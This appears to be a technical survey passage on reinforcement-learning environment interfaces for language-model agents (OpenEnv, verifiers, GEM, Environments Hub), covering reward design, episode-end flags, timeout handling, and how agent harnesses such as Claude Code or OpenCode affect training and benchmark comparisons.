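Meta and Hugging Face launched OpenEnv on October 23, 2025, announcing it in Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025). An OpenEnv environment normally runs as a server in a container, and the training program connects to it over a network through a small client program. RL-Glue's external mode had a similar design. The network adds some delay to each step, but this hardly matters when a step takes a minute.

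The client has three main calls. `reset()` starts an episode, `step(action)` submits an action, and `state()` returns a record of the environment's internal state, such as the episode's identifier and the number of steps so far. Gymnasium's basic interface has no equivalent of `state()`. The call can't restore a state, so it isn't enough for a tree search. If the record includes hidden information, the environment's author has to make sure the agent can't read it.

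Each environment defines its own types for actions, observations and states, with named fields. In the word game Wordle, the action is a five-letter guess, and the observation shows which letters are correct, misplaced or absent. A calendar environment would have fields such as an operation and a date. The server checks that each action fits the declared type.

These types mainly help the programmer convert a language model's text into a valid action. Unlike Gymnasium's spaces, they don't determine the size of the policy network, because a language model already reads and writes text, so the same network can play Wordle and manage a calendar.

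Many agents also use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools. In OpenEnv, MCP describes the tools that the agent may use, while `reset`, `step` and `state` belong to the training system. An agent can therefore search a calendar or book a meeting, but it shouldn't be able to restart an episode that is going badly.

The division also helps after training. Hugging Face's *Core API* describes a production mode in which the server omits the web addresses for `reset`, `step` and `state`. A deployed agent can keep the tools it trained with but has no training controls, which make little sense once it is booking real meetings. Not every environment supports this. Wordle, for instance, has its own action type instead of MCP tools, so the Agentic AI Foundation advises developers to check which interface an environment supports.

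OpenEnv's developers have changed their minds about rewards. Hugging Face's *Concepts* says that the environment computes them through a *rubric*, an object that can combine several scores. But Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) calls OpenEnv "a protocol layer, not a reward framework" and announces plans to let other libraries define the reward. This would make OpenEnv easier to combine with existing tools, but an environment's name would no longer identify the task, because two researchers could attach different rewards to the same environment.

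The same announcement, from June 2026, put a committee in charge of OpenEnv, with members including Meta's PyTorch group, NVIDIA, Prime Intellect and Hugging Face. On October 22, 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation named OpenEnv as one of four new projects. Shared ownership may make OpenEnv less likely to be neglected, as Gym was under a single company. The interface is less settled than Gymnasium's, and Hugging Face still described OpenEnv as experimental in August 2026.

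### One completion flag or two

OpenEnv's interface is still changing, including how it reports the end of an episode. In June 2026, its documentation page listed separate `terminated` and `truncated` flags, matching Hugging Face's description of a step's result at the time. By August, the same page listed a single flag, `done`, although its sample loop still checked `result.terminated`. The API reference also defines only `done`, and the Agentic AI Foundation's October description mentions one completion status.

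OpenEnv has returned to a single flag for the end of an episode, the design that Gym abandoned in 2022. An environment's author can still use the accompanying metadata to record why an episode ended, but programmers may overlook it, as they did in Gym. Missing this information matters more for PPO, which bootstraps, than for GRPO, which is popular for training language models and does not bootstrap. This may be why the developers accepted a single flag.

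GEM keeps the `terminated` and `truncated` flags, and Liu and colleagues tell users to check `terminated` before they bootstrap. Their sample environment, which asks the model to reverse a string, sets both flags to true after its only step. The training target is still correct if the program checks `terminated`, but anyone who counted truncations would conclude that every episode had been cut short.

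### Environments that run the model

INTELLECT-3's environments use verifiers, a library from Prime Intellect that departs further from Gym. Each environment is a Python package with four parts:

- a dataset of tasks, with the prompt and whatever the scoring needs, such as the correct answer or a set of test cases;
- a `rollout` method, which carries out a whole attempt;
- a `Rubric`, which holds one or more reward functions and their weights;
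- a `load_environment` function, which sets everything up.

The training program gives the environment a task and a connection to the model. The environment then requests responses from the model, runs the model's tool calls and returns the finished attempt with its tokens, their probabilities and the rewards. The environment now contains the interaction loop, which RL-Glue left to an experiment program and Gym left to the user.

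Every algorithm that uses the package therefore gets the same loop, and researchers can use the same code for training and testing. But an algorithm has less control between turns. A tree search that tries two continuations of a half-finished attempt would need a different `rollout` method. OpenEnv's developers have also had to accommodate agents that come with their own loop. Hugging Face's *Coding Agent Training with TRL (Pi)* trains a complete coding agent, including its harness (the program around the model that manages prompts and tools), while OpenEnv records what the agent does.

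A `Rubric` can score each attempt separately or score a group of attempts at the same problem together, for example by ranking them. Group scores don't fit the reward function R(s, a, s′), because the reward for one attempt also depends on the others. `step` couldn't return such a reward at the end of an episode, since the other attempts might still be running.

Relative scores also make poor learning curves. Suppose a judge compares four essays in pairs, and each essay's reward is the share of the other three that it beats. Without ties, the rewards might be 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0, with an average of ½. If training makes all four essays much better, the average is still ½, because every comparison produces one winner and one loser. Models trained with two different algorithms would both average ½, even if one wrote better essays. To compare the algorithms, researchers would have to judge the two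 models' essays against each other or against a fixed set of essays.

### Packages of tasks

Many frameworks for training language models keep their environments in folders inside the training code. According to Senghaas and colleagues, this makes it hard to track versions or to change only the environment. Liu and colleagues add that environments with the same name often differ between codebases, as the Mountain Car packages did twenty years earlier.

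Prime Intellect launched the Environments Hub on August 27, 2025, as a public registry for verifiers environments. Each environment is a separate package with its own version number, and researchers can specify exact versions of the other software it needs. INTELLECT-3 trained on environments from the hub, which included 21,200 mathematics problems, 29,300 science problems, 11,600 logic puzzles and 8,600 programming problems, as well as web research and software repair tasks. A class called `EnvGroup` combined these environments so that the training program could treat them as one.

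The training program sorted these problems by how often the model solved them, controlled how many it drew from each difficulty level, and discarded attempts at problems the model always or never solved. This saves computation, but the mix of problems behind the average training reward keeps changing, so a separate test on fixed problems gives a better measure of progress.

In July 2026, Prime Intellect made 23 existing collections of tasks, about 365,000 tasks in all, available through one interface. Roughly 198,000 are software engineering tasks in more than 20 programming languages, 137,600 involve searching for information, and 28,600 take place in a command-line terminal. A researcher can start an evaluation on any collection with one command, specifying the harness as a separate option. The company also corrected some of the original datasets, so a score on a corrected version may not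 match one on the original.

However, no single interface has replaced the others. HuggingEnvs, a collection of open environments, offers the same three tasks (a programming task, Wordle and a desktop-computer task) in six frameworks, including OpenEnv, verifiers and GEM. This can mean maintaining 18 versions, the kind of work a common interface was supposed to remove. Training libraries can hide some of the differences. Hugging Face's training library accepts OpenEnv, OpenReward and Harbor environments through the same set of calls, according to its *TRL documentation*.

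### Four algorithms on GEM

Liu and colleagues used GEM's common interface to compare four training algorithms on eight environments. Three were reasoning tasks in which the model gave a single response. The rest included games such as Sudoku and Minesweeper, and mathematics and question-answering tasks in which the model could use tools. All four algorithms were used to train models from the Qwen3 family and ran in the same training library.

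The algorithms differ mainly in how strongly they encourage or discourage each response. REINFORCE uses the return from that response onward. GRPO makes several attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's total, divides by the standard deviation, and assigns the result to every response in that attempt. REINFORCE with return batch normalisation (ReBN) similarly normalises the returns of individual responses across the whole batch.

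Suppose attempt A at a puzzle makes two correct moves and then a wrong one, for rewards of 1, 1 and 0, while attempt B makes three wrong moves. Without discounting, the algorithms give these weights to the moves:

| Algorithm | A, move 1 | A, move 2 | A, move 3 (wrong) | B, each move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| ReBN | 1.96 | 0.65 | −0.65 | −0.65 |

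GRPO makes A's wrong move more likely because the attempt as a whole went well. REINFORCE gives the wrong moves a weight of 0, so they produce no direct update. ReBN makes all four wrong moves less likely. PPO has no fixed row in the table because its weights depend on a second network's estimates of future reward.

The results mostly fit this explanation. GRPO did reasonably well on the three single-response tasks but less well in the number-guessing game and Sudoku. Plain REINFORCE did well in most environments but settled on weaker policies in Sudoku. PPO reached the highest return in Sudoku but did badly in Minesweeper, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training its second network. ReBN consistently improved on REINFORCE, and they conclude that it matched or beat PPO and GRPO in every environment.

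This comparison is useful but not a final ranking. The paper presents the results as learning curves, without giving final scores or the number of seeds. The algorithms shared one set of hyperparameters, which may have suited some better than others. In the games, the algorithms that use a discount factor had it set to 0.9, while GRPO summed rewards without discounting, so it optimised a somewhat different objective. Liu and colleagues also modified GRPO to remove a known bias related to response length, and applied PPO to whole responses instead of single tokens.

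Another experiment gives more direct evidence that the interface works as intended. Liu and colleagues connected GEM to five training libraries and trained agents on two of its environments. The learning curves followed similar trends with all five libraries. Liu and colleagues attribute the small differences to the libraries' design and to chance.

The tools in an environment can matter as much as the training. In GEM, a tool is a wrapper that a researcher can add to any task. With a model of four billion parameters, the average score on five mathematics tests changed as follows:

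| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Without Python | 35.3 | 41.4 |
| With Python | 36.2 | 49.8 |

Python made almost no difference to scores before training, but a difference of 8.4 points afterwards. After training, the average question-answering score was 22.7 without a search tool and 43.7 with one, so an algorithm tested with search could look far better than one tested without it. Liu and colleagues also found that small differences in the program that checks mathematical answers changed the scores substantially, so they advise readers to compare these numbers only with each other.

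### When a model is part of the environment

Some environments contain a language model of their own. In TAU-bench, an assistant handles customer-service requests from a customer played by a language model. Liu and colleagues varied both models on 115 retail tasks. The strongest assistant succeeded 61.7% of the time with the strongest customer but only 41.7% with the weakest. The weakest assistant succeeded 44.3% of the time with the strongest customer, more often than the strongest assistant did with the weakest customer. The version of the customer model is therefore as much a part of the task as the physics engine is in Ant.

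Models also serve as judges. In INTELLECT-3's mathematics environment, a program compares each answer with the known solution, and a second model checks the answers that the program rejects. Senghaas and colleagues added this check because the program had rejected a noticeable share of correct answers.

The watercolour project relied on judges much more heavily, because there is no correct painting of a hibiscus. One judge was a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer. The other compared each painting with four references from a pool of 178 that the project's author, Sergio Paniego, had rated by hand. Paniego trained three versions of the painting model with different weights for the two judges:

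| Weight of comparison with the pool | Weight of general preference | Training updates | Average reward, first third | Average reward, final third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 60 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 110 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 110 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

All three versions improved, but the values in the last column can't be used to rank them because each row uses a different reward. Paniego considered the paintings from the third version the most varied and interesting, although its reward was lower than the second version's.

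The references also changed from one update to the next. In the third version, the reward fell by half a point between updates 11 and 12, mostly because update 12 happened to have the hardest references of the run. This did little harm to training, since GRPO compares paintings with the same references, but it made the learning curve misleading.

### Timeouts that looked like bad paintings

The browser had 90 seconds to render each painting, and many paintings took nearly that long. The judges ran on other servers, which sometimes didn't respond. At first, the environment treated a rendering timeout or a missing judge response like a bad painting and returned a reward of 0. According to Hugging Face, this affected about 1.5% of attempts across all runs and 5.2% in the worst run.

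These rates sound harmless, but GRPO compares each painting with the average of its group of eight. If failures are independent, 11% of groups contain at least one at the lower rate, and 35% at the higher. Suppose seven paintings score 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, and the eighth times out. The false zero lowers the group's average from 0.70 to about 0.61. Paniego had turned off GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so each painting's weight is simply its score minus the average:

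| Score | Weight if the timeout counts as 0 | Weight if the timeout is left out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| 0.65 | +0.04 | −0.05 |
| 0.70 | +0.09 | 0 |
| 0.75 | +0.14 | +0.05 |
| 0.80 | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| Timed out | −0.61 | None |

With the false zero, the model learns to produce more paintings like the one that scored 0.65, although that painting was worse than average. Within the group, it learns most strongly to avoid whatever it did in the eighth painting, which nobody had judged. This error is harder to notice than a crash. When a bug in OpenEnv's client made every call fail after a lost connection, it ruined two runs, but the failure was easier to notice because the runs stopped.

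Paniego changed the environment to return `None` instead of 0 when the infrastructure fails, and the training program now leaves those attempts out of the group. This works because OpenEnv allows a reward to be a number or `None`. Senghaas and colleagues similarly exclude an attempt from training if its container fails. NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's interface for language-model agents, also has servers that handle failures, according to its *Release Notes*.

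`None` is still somewhat ambiguous because it is also the default reward in OpenEnv, and may only mean that the environment gives no reward until the episode ends. A separate field for the cause would be clearer, for the same reason that Gymnasium has separate flags for termination and truncation.

Leaving an attempt out is right only if the agent didn't cause the failure. If a model writes a program that never finishes, the timeout is the model's fault and a reward of 0 is fair. The watercolour timeouts may be only partly the model's fault. If elaborate paintings take longer to render, a reward of 0 teaches the model to paint simply, while excluding the timeouts means it rarely gets feedback on elaborate paintings. Any comparison of algorithms should therefore include the number of excluded attempts. If algorithm A loses 10% of its attempts to timeouts and algorithm B loses 1%, A's average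 may leave out many of its most difficult attempts.

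## What the harness between model and environment changes

A language model rarely calls `step` itself. It takes in text and generates more text, and a harness connects it to the environment. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes the harness as a loop that requests each response from the model, runs any tool calls in the response and eventually ends the attempt. Many papers call this program a "scaffold". Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode are well-known harnesses for programming.

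Suppose the task is to fix a bug. The harness builds a prompt from its own instructions, a description of the available tools and the bug report. The model's response contains a command, such as a search for a function name. The harness extracts the command, runs it in the container, shortens the output if necessary and adds it to the conversation. After many rounds, the conversation may no longer fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Some harnesses then replace the older rounds with a summary, while others end the attempt.

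Two harnesses can give the same model different observations and actions in the same environment, much as two sets of Atari wrappers can. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that a benchmark score is the joint result of the model and all these choices, although the score is usually published under the model's name alone.

### Two algorithms in two harnesses

Imagine that a researcher trains copies of one model with algorithms A and B, in harness X and in harness Y, and tests each copy in the harness it trained in. These invented scores are percentages of tasks solved:

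| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 52 | 44 | 48 |
| Algorithm B | 47 | 51 | 49 |

An evaluation that used only harness X would show A beating B by 5 points, while one that used only harness Y would show B beating A by 7. Running more seeds wouldn't reveal this disagreement, because it would only make the estimate for the one harness tested more precise. Averaging the two results gives B a one-point lead, which doesn't match the result under either harness.

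*MedicalHarness* (2026) has a way to separate these effects for models and harnesses, which works equally well for algorithms. It splits each score into five terms:

score = μ + α + β + γ + ε

Here μ is the overall mean, α the effect of the model (or algorithm), β the effect of the harness, γ their interaction, and ε the deviation of a single run. In the table, μ is 48.5, algorithm A has an effect of −0.5 and harness X has an effect of +1. These add up to 49 for A in X, but the actual score is 52, so the interaction there is +3, and it is either +3 or −3 in the other cells.

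Squaring the effects and adding them up over the four cells gives 1 for the algorithm, 4 for the harness and 36 for the interaction, so the interaction accounts for 88% of the variation. A real study would also have to repeat each run, because γ can't be separated from ε with only one run per cell.

### What happens when researchers swap the harness

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, carried out 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. To make this manageable, they required every harness to provide a single function, `run`, that takes a task and returns a response. On a benchmark of web tasks, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI's models with SeeAct. Harnesses built for a particular benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one, winning 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific papers and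 11 of 12 on repairing software, but the general-purpose harness was usually cheaper.

A harness can contain some of the answers. Kapoor and colleagues found that an official harness for TAU-bench, the customer-service benchmark, included test tasks among the examples in its prompt, so they dropped that harness from their analysis.

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and programming tasks. Six of the seven harnesses were the best choice for at least one model. For nine of the models, the gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points out of 100. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, it was 39.2. Their results include a reversal like the invented one above:

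| | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.7 | 64.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 60.0 | 67.3 |

Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, however, and seven runs would differ by chance even if all seven harnesses were equally good. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, chance alone produces an average gap of about 4 points between the best and worst of seven. In another test, they used some of the tasks to choose the best harness for each model, then tried it on the rest. Compared with using one harness for all models, this changed the mean scores by at most 0.14 points but raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.6 points.

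In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. They used Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a harness whose only tool is a command line. To account for luck, they reran many of the combinations with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, as did rerunning the same harness. On 447 easier tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent over four models was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

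Scores did differ between harnesses for some combinations of model and task. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the easier tasks, apparently because it didn't continue responses that reached the maximum length. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs. The kind of task seems to matter as well, since OpenCode was the best of seven harnesses for Qwen3.8-27B in *Harness-Bench*.

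Two other studies also found that the choice of model matters far more than the choice of harness. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), where agents organise scattered information, the average effect of a harness was between −0.7 and +0.6 points, while the models' averages spanned 27.2 points. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated that, across many benchmarks, the range of model effects was 5.2 times as wide as the range of harness effects.

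These results are reassuring for comparisons between a strong model and a weak one, but less so for comparisons between two training algorithms on the same model. The algorithms' scores might differ by only 2 or 3 points, and an unlucky pairing of model and harness can change a score by much more than that. All of these studies also changed the harness only after the models were trained, so they suggest that the ranking of training algorithms could depend on the harness but don't show how often it does.

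Part of a measured harness effect can come from the adapter, the code that connects the harness to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite an earlier comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. A common environment interface was supposed to prevent such differences, but it standardises only the environment's side. Each harness still needs code that turns observations into prompts and the model's text into actions.

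### Do models need the harness they trained with?

OpenEnv's maintainers think that training a model in the harness it will use gives it a considerable advantage. In their June 2026 announcement, Hugging Face wrote that leading laboratories train their models and harnesses to work closely together, and gave GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 as examples. These models can use other harnesses to some extent, but the maintainers argue that nothing is as efficient as training with the harness. Developers of open models don't have this advantage, because their users combine any model with any harness.

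Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, tested the same two models. Each attempted 80 programming tasks in its maker's harness and in a neutral one. Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of the tasks in its maker's harness and 50.0% in the neutral one, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% and 54.4%. The 95% interval for Opus 4.8's difference (maker's harness minus neutral) runs from −10.0 to +7.5 points, so either harness could still have a moderate advantage for that model.

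The average for Opus 4.8 may also combine two opposite effects. Its maker's harness was 9.0 points worse on 61 tasks from software repositories and 23.7 points better on 19 contest problems. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way only after seeing the results, so somebody should repeat the test before relying on it. The harness's time limit also affected scores, since 22 of the 81 runs that reached it had already produced a correct solution.

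Stronger models may adapt better to different harnesses. micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, looked at data from the company Ramp, which ran models in their usual harnesses and in a generic one with only a command line. Fable 5.2 lost 0.4 points in the generic harness and Opus 5.5 gained 3.4, while GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model, lost 9.8. But GPT-6.1 Terra also lost 9.8 points, and Muse Wonder, about as capable by the index micjm used, lost only 0.8. Yao and colleagues also found that models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76).

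### Why text isn't enough for training

For evaluation, a harness can treat the model as a service that takes text and returns text. The training program needs more. PPO and most versions of GRPO compare the probability of each token before and after an update:

ratio = π_new(token | context) / π_old(token | context)

If the model chose a token with probability 0.20 and the updated model gives it probability 0.24, the ratio of the new probability to the old is 1.2. The algorithm uses this ratio to set the size of the policy update, so it needs the token, its original probability and the exact context in which the model chose it.

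A transcript doesn't reliably record which tokens the model generated or the context in which it generated them. The same text can correspond to several token sequences. For instance, the model might generate "resetting" as "reset" and "ting", while the software that converts the transcript back into tokens splits it into "res" and "etting". The algorithm would then adjust the probability of "res", which the model didn't generate. The context may also be wrong if the harness reformatted a command or summarised the conversation between two calls. The training program also needs a record of which tokens came from the model, because it shouldn't train the model to produce the output of its tools.

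One solution is to have the harness call the training program for every response. A web-task example in Hugging Face's OpenEnv documentation does this with a function called `model_step`, which returns the text, the token IDs, their log probabilities and exactly one tool call. This works only if a developer writes or changes the harness to use the function. Claude Code and OpenCode already have their own loops and are built to request text from a model server.

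### Recording tokens while the harness runs unchanged

A *capture proxy* lets such a harness take part in training without modification. It is a small server that looks to the harness like its usual model server:

1. The researcher gives the harness the proxy's address in place of the usual one.
2. When the harness requests a response, the proxy forwards the request to the model in training.
3. The proxy stores the tokens and their probabilities, and returns ordinary text to the harness.
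4. After the attempt, the training program combines these records with the reward from the environment.

Hugging Face documents this method for training with OpenCode, which runs its own tool loop. FineEnvs' *The ultimate guide to multi-harness RL* covers training open models inside many existing harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex.

The proxy receives separate requests, so the conversations have to be reconstructed before training. The requests may not form one continuous conversation, because a harness may summarise it halfway through or start a second one for a subtask. According to the summary in DAIR.AI's *Reinforcement Learning*, ClawGym II arranges the recorded requests in a tree, where requests that begin with the same text share a branch. PPO or GRPO can then train on the reconstructed conversations. One open model with 30 billion parameters improved by 9.98 points when it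 trained through OpenClaw and by 14.81 through Claude Code. Claude Code isn't necessarily the better harness for training, since the model may have started from a lower score there. ClawGym II also trained one model in both harnesses together.

Hugging Face's *Introducing harness adapters* (2026) instead specialises the model for each harness. The original weights stay fixed, and reinforcement learning inside the harness trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. *Hugging Face、Qwen3.8-27Bハーネス別LoRAアダプター公開* (2026), from the Japanese news site らぼまる, quotes the results for Qwen3.8-27B in a harness called Pi. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 39% to 55%, while average tokens per task fell from 2,900 to 1,500.

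Those figures don't show whether the model became better at command-line tasks in general or only at using Pi. Testing the Pi adapter in OpenCode would help to distinguish the two. Overspecialising is a real risk. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on recordings from one harness lost up to 29 points when they moved to another, while models without this training varied far less.

### One harness or many

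When researchers compare two training algorithms using the same version of a single harness, such as mini-SWE-agent, a difference in scores can't come from different prompts or tools. But Kapoor and colleagues found that four or more of their models had been tested in the same harness on only two of their nine benchmarks. The version matters too, because popular harnesses are updated more than twice a day, according to research that Liu and Han cite.

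But a fixed harness can still favor one algorithm over another. Suppose algorithm A trains the model to write long explanations before it acts, and the harness cuts off long responses, as OpenCode did with Qwen3.8-27B. Algorithm A would score lower because of a habit that would do no harm, or even raise its score, in another harness.

Researchers have reason to train and test models in several harnesses, because users will bring their own and a model that works only in the researcher's harness isn't much use to them. Harbor, a new framework for running agent tasks, makes such experiments easier to set up by keeping the task, the harness and the container system separate. Researchers can therefore train on the same tasks with different sets of tools, as Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* explains.

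The main objection to training both algorithms in both harnesses is the extra compute. With five seeds per algorithm, one harness requires 10 training runs and two require 20. As a compromise, a researcher can train in one harness and test the finished models in another, which adds 10 test runs but no training. If A still leads, the result is more likely to hold for other users. If the order changes, A's advantage depends on the harness, and the researcher should probably run the full two-by-two experiment before recommending either algorithm.
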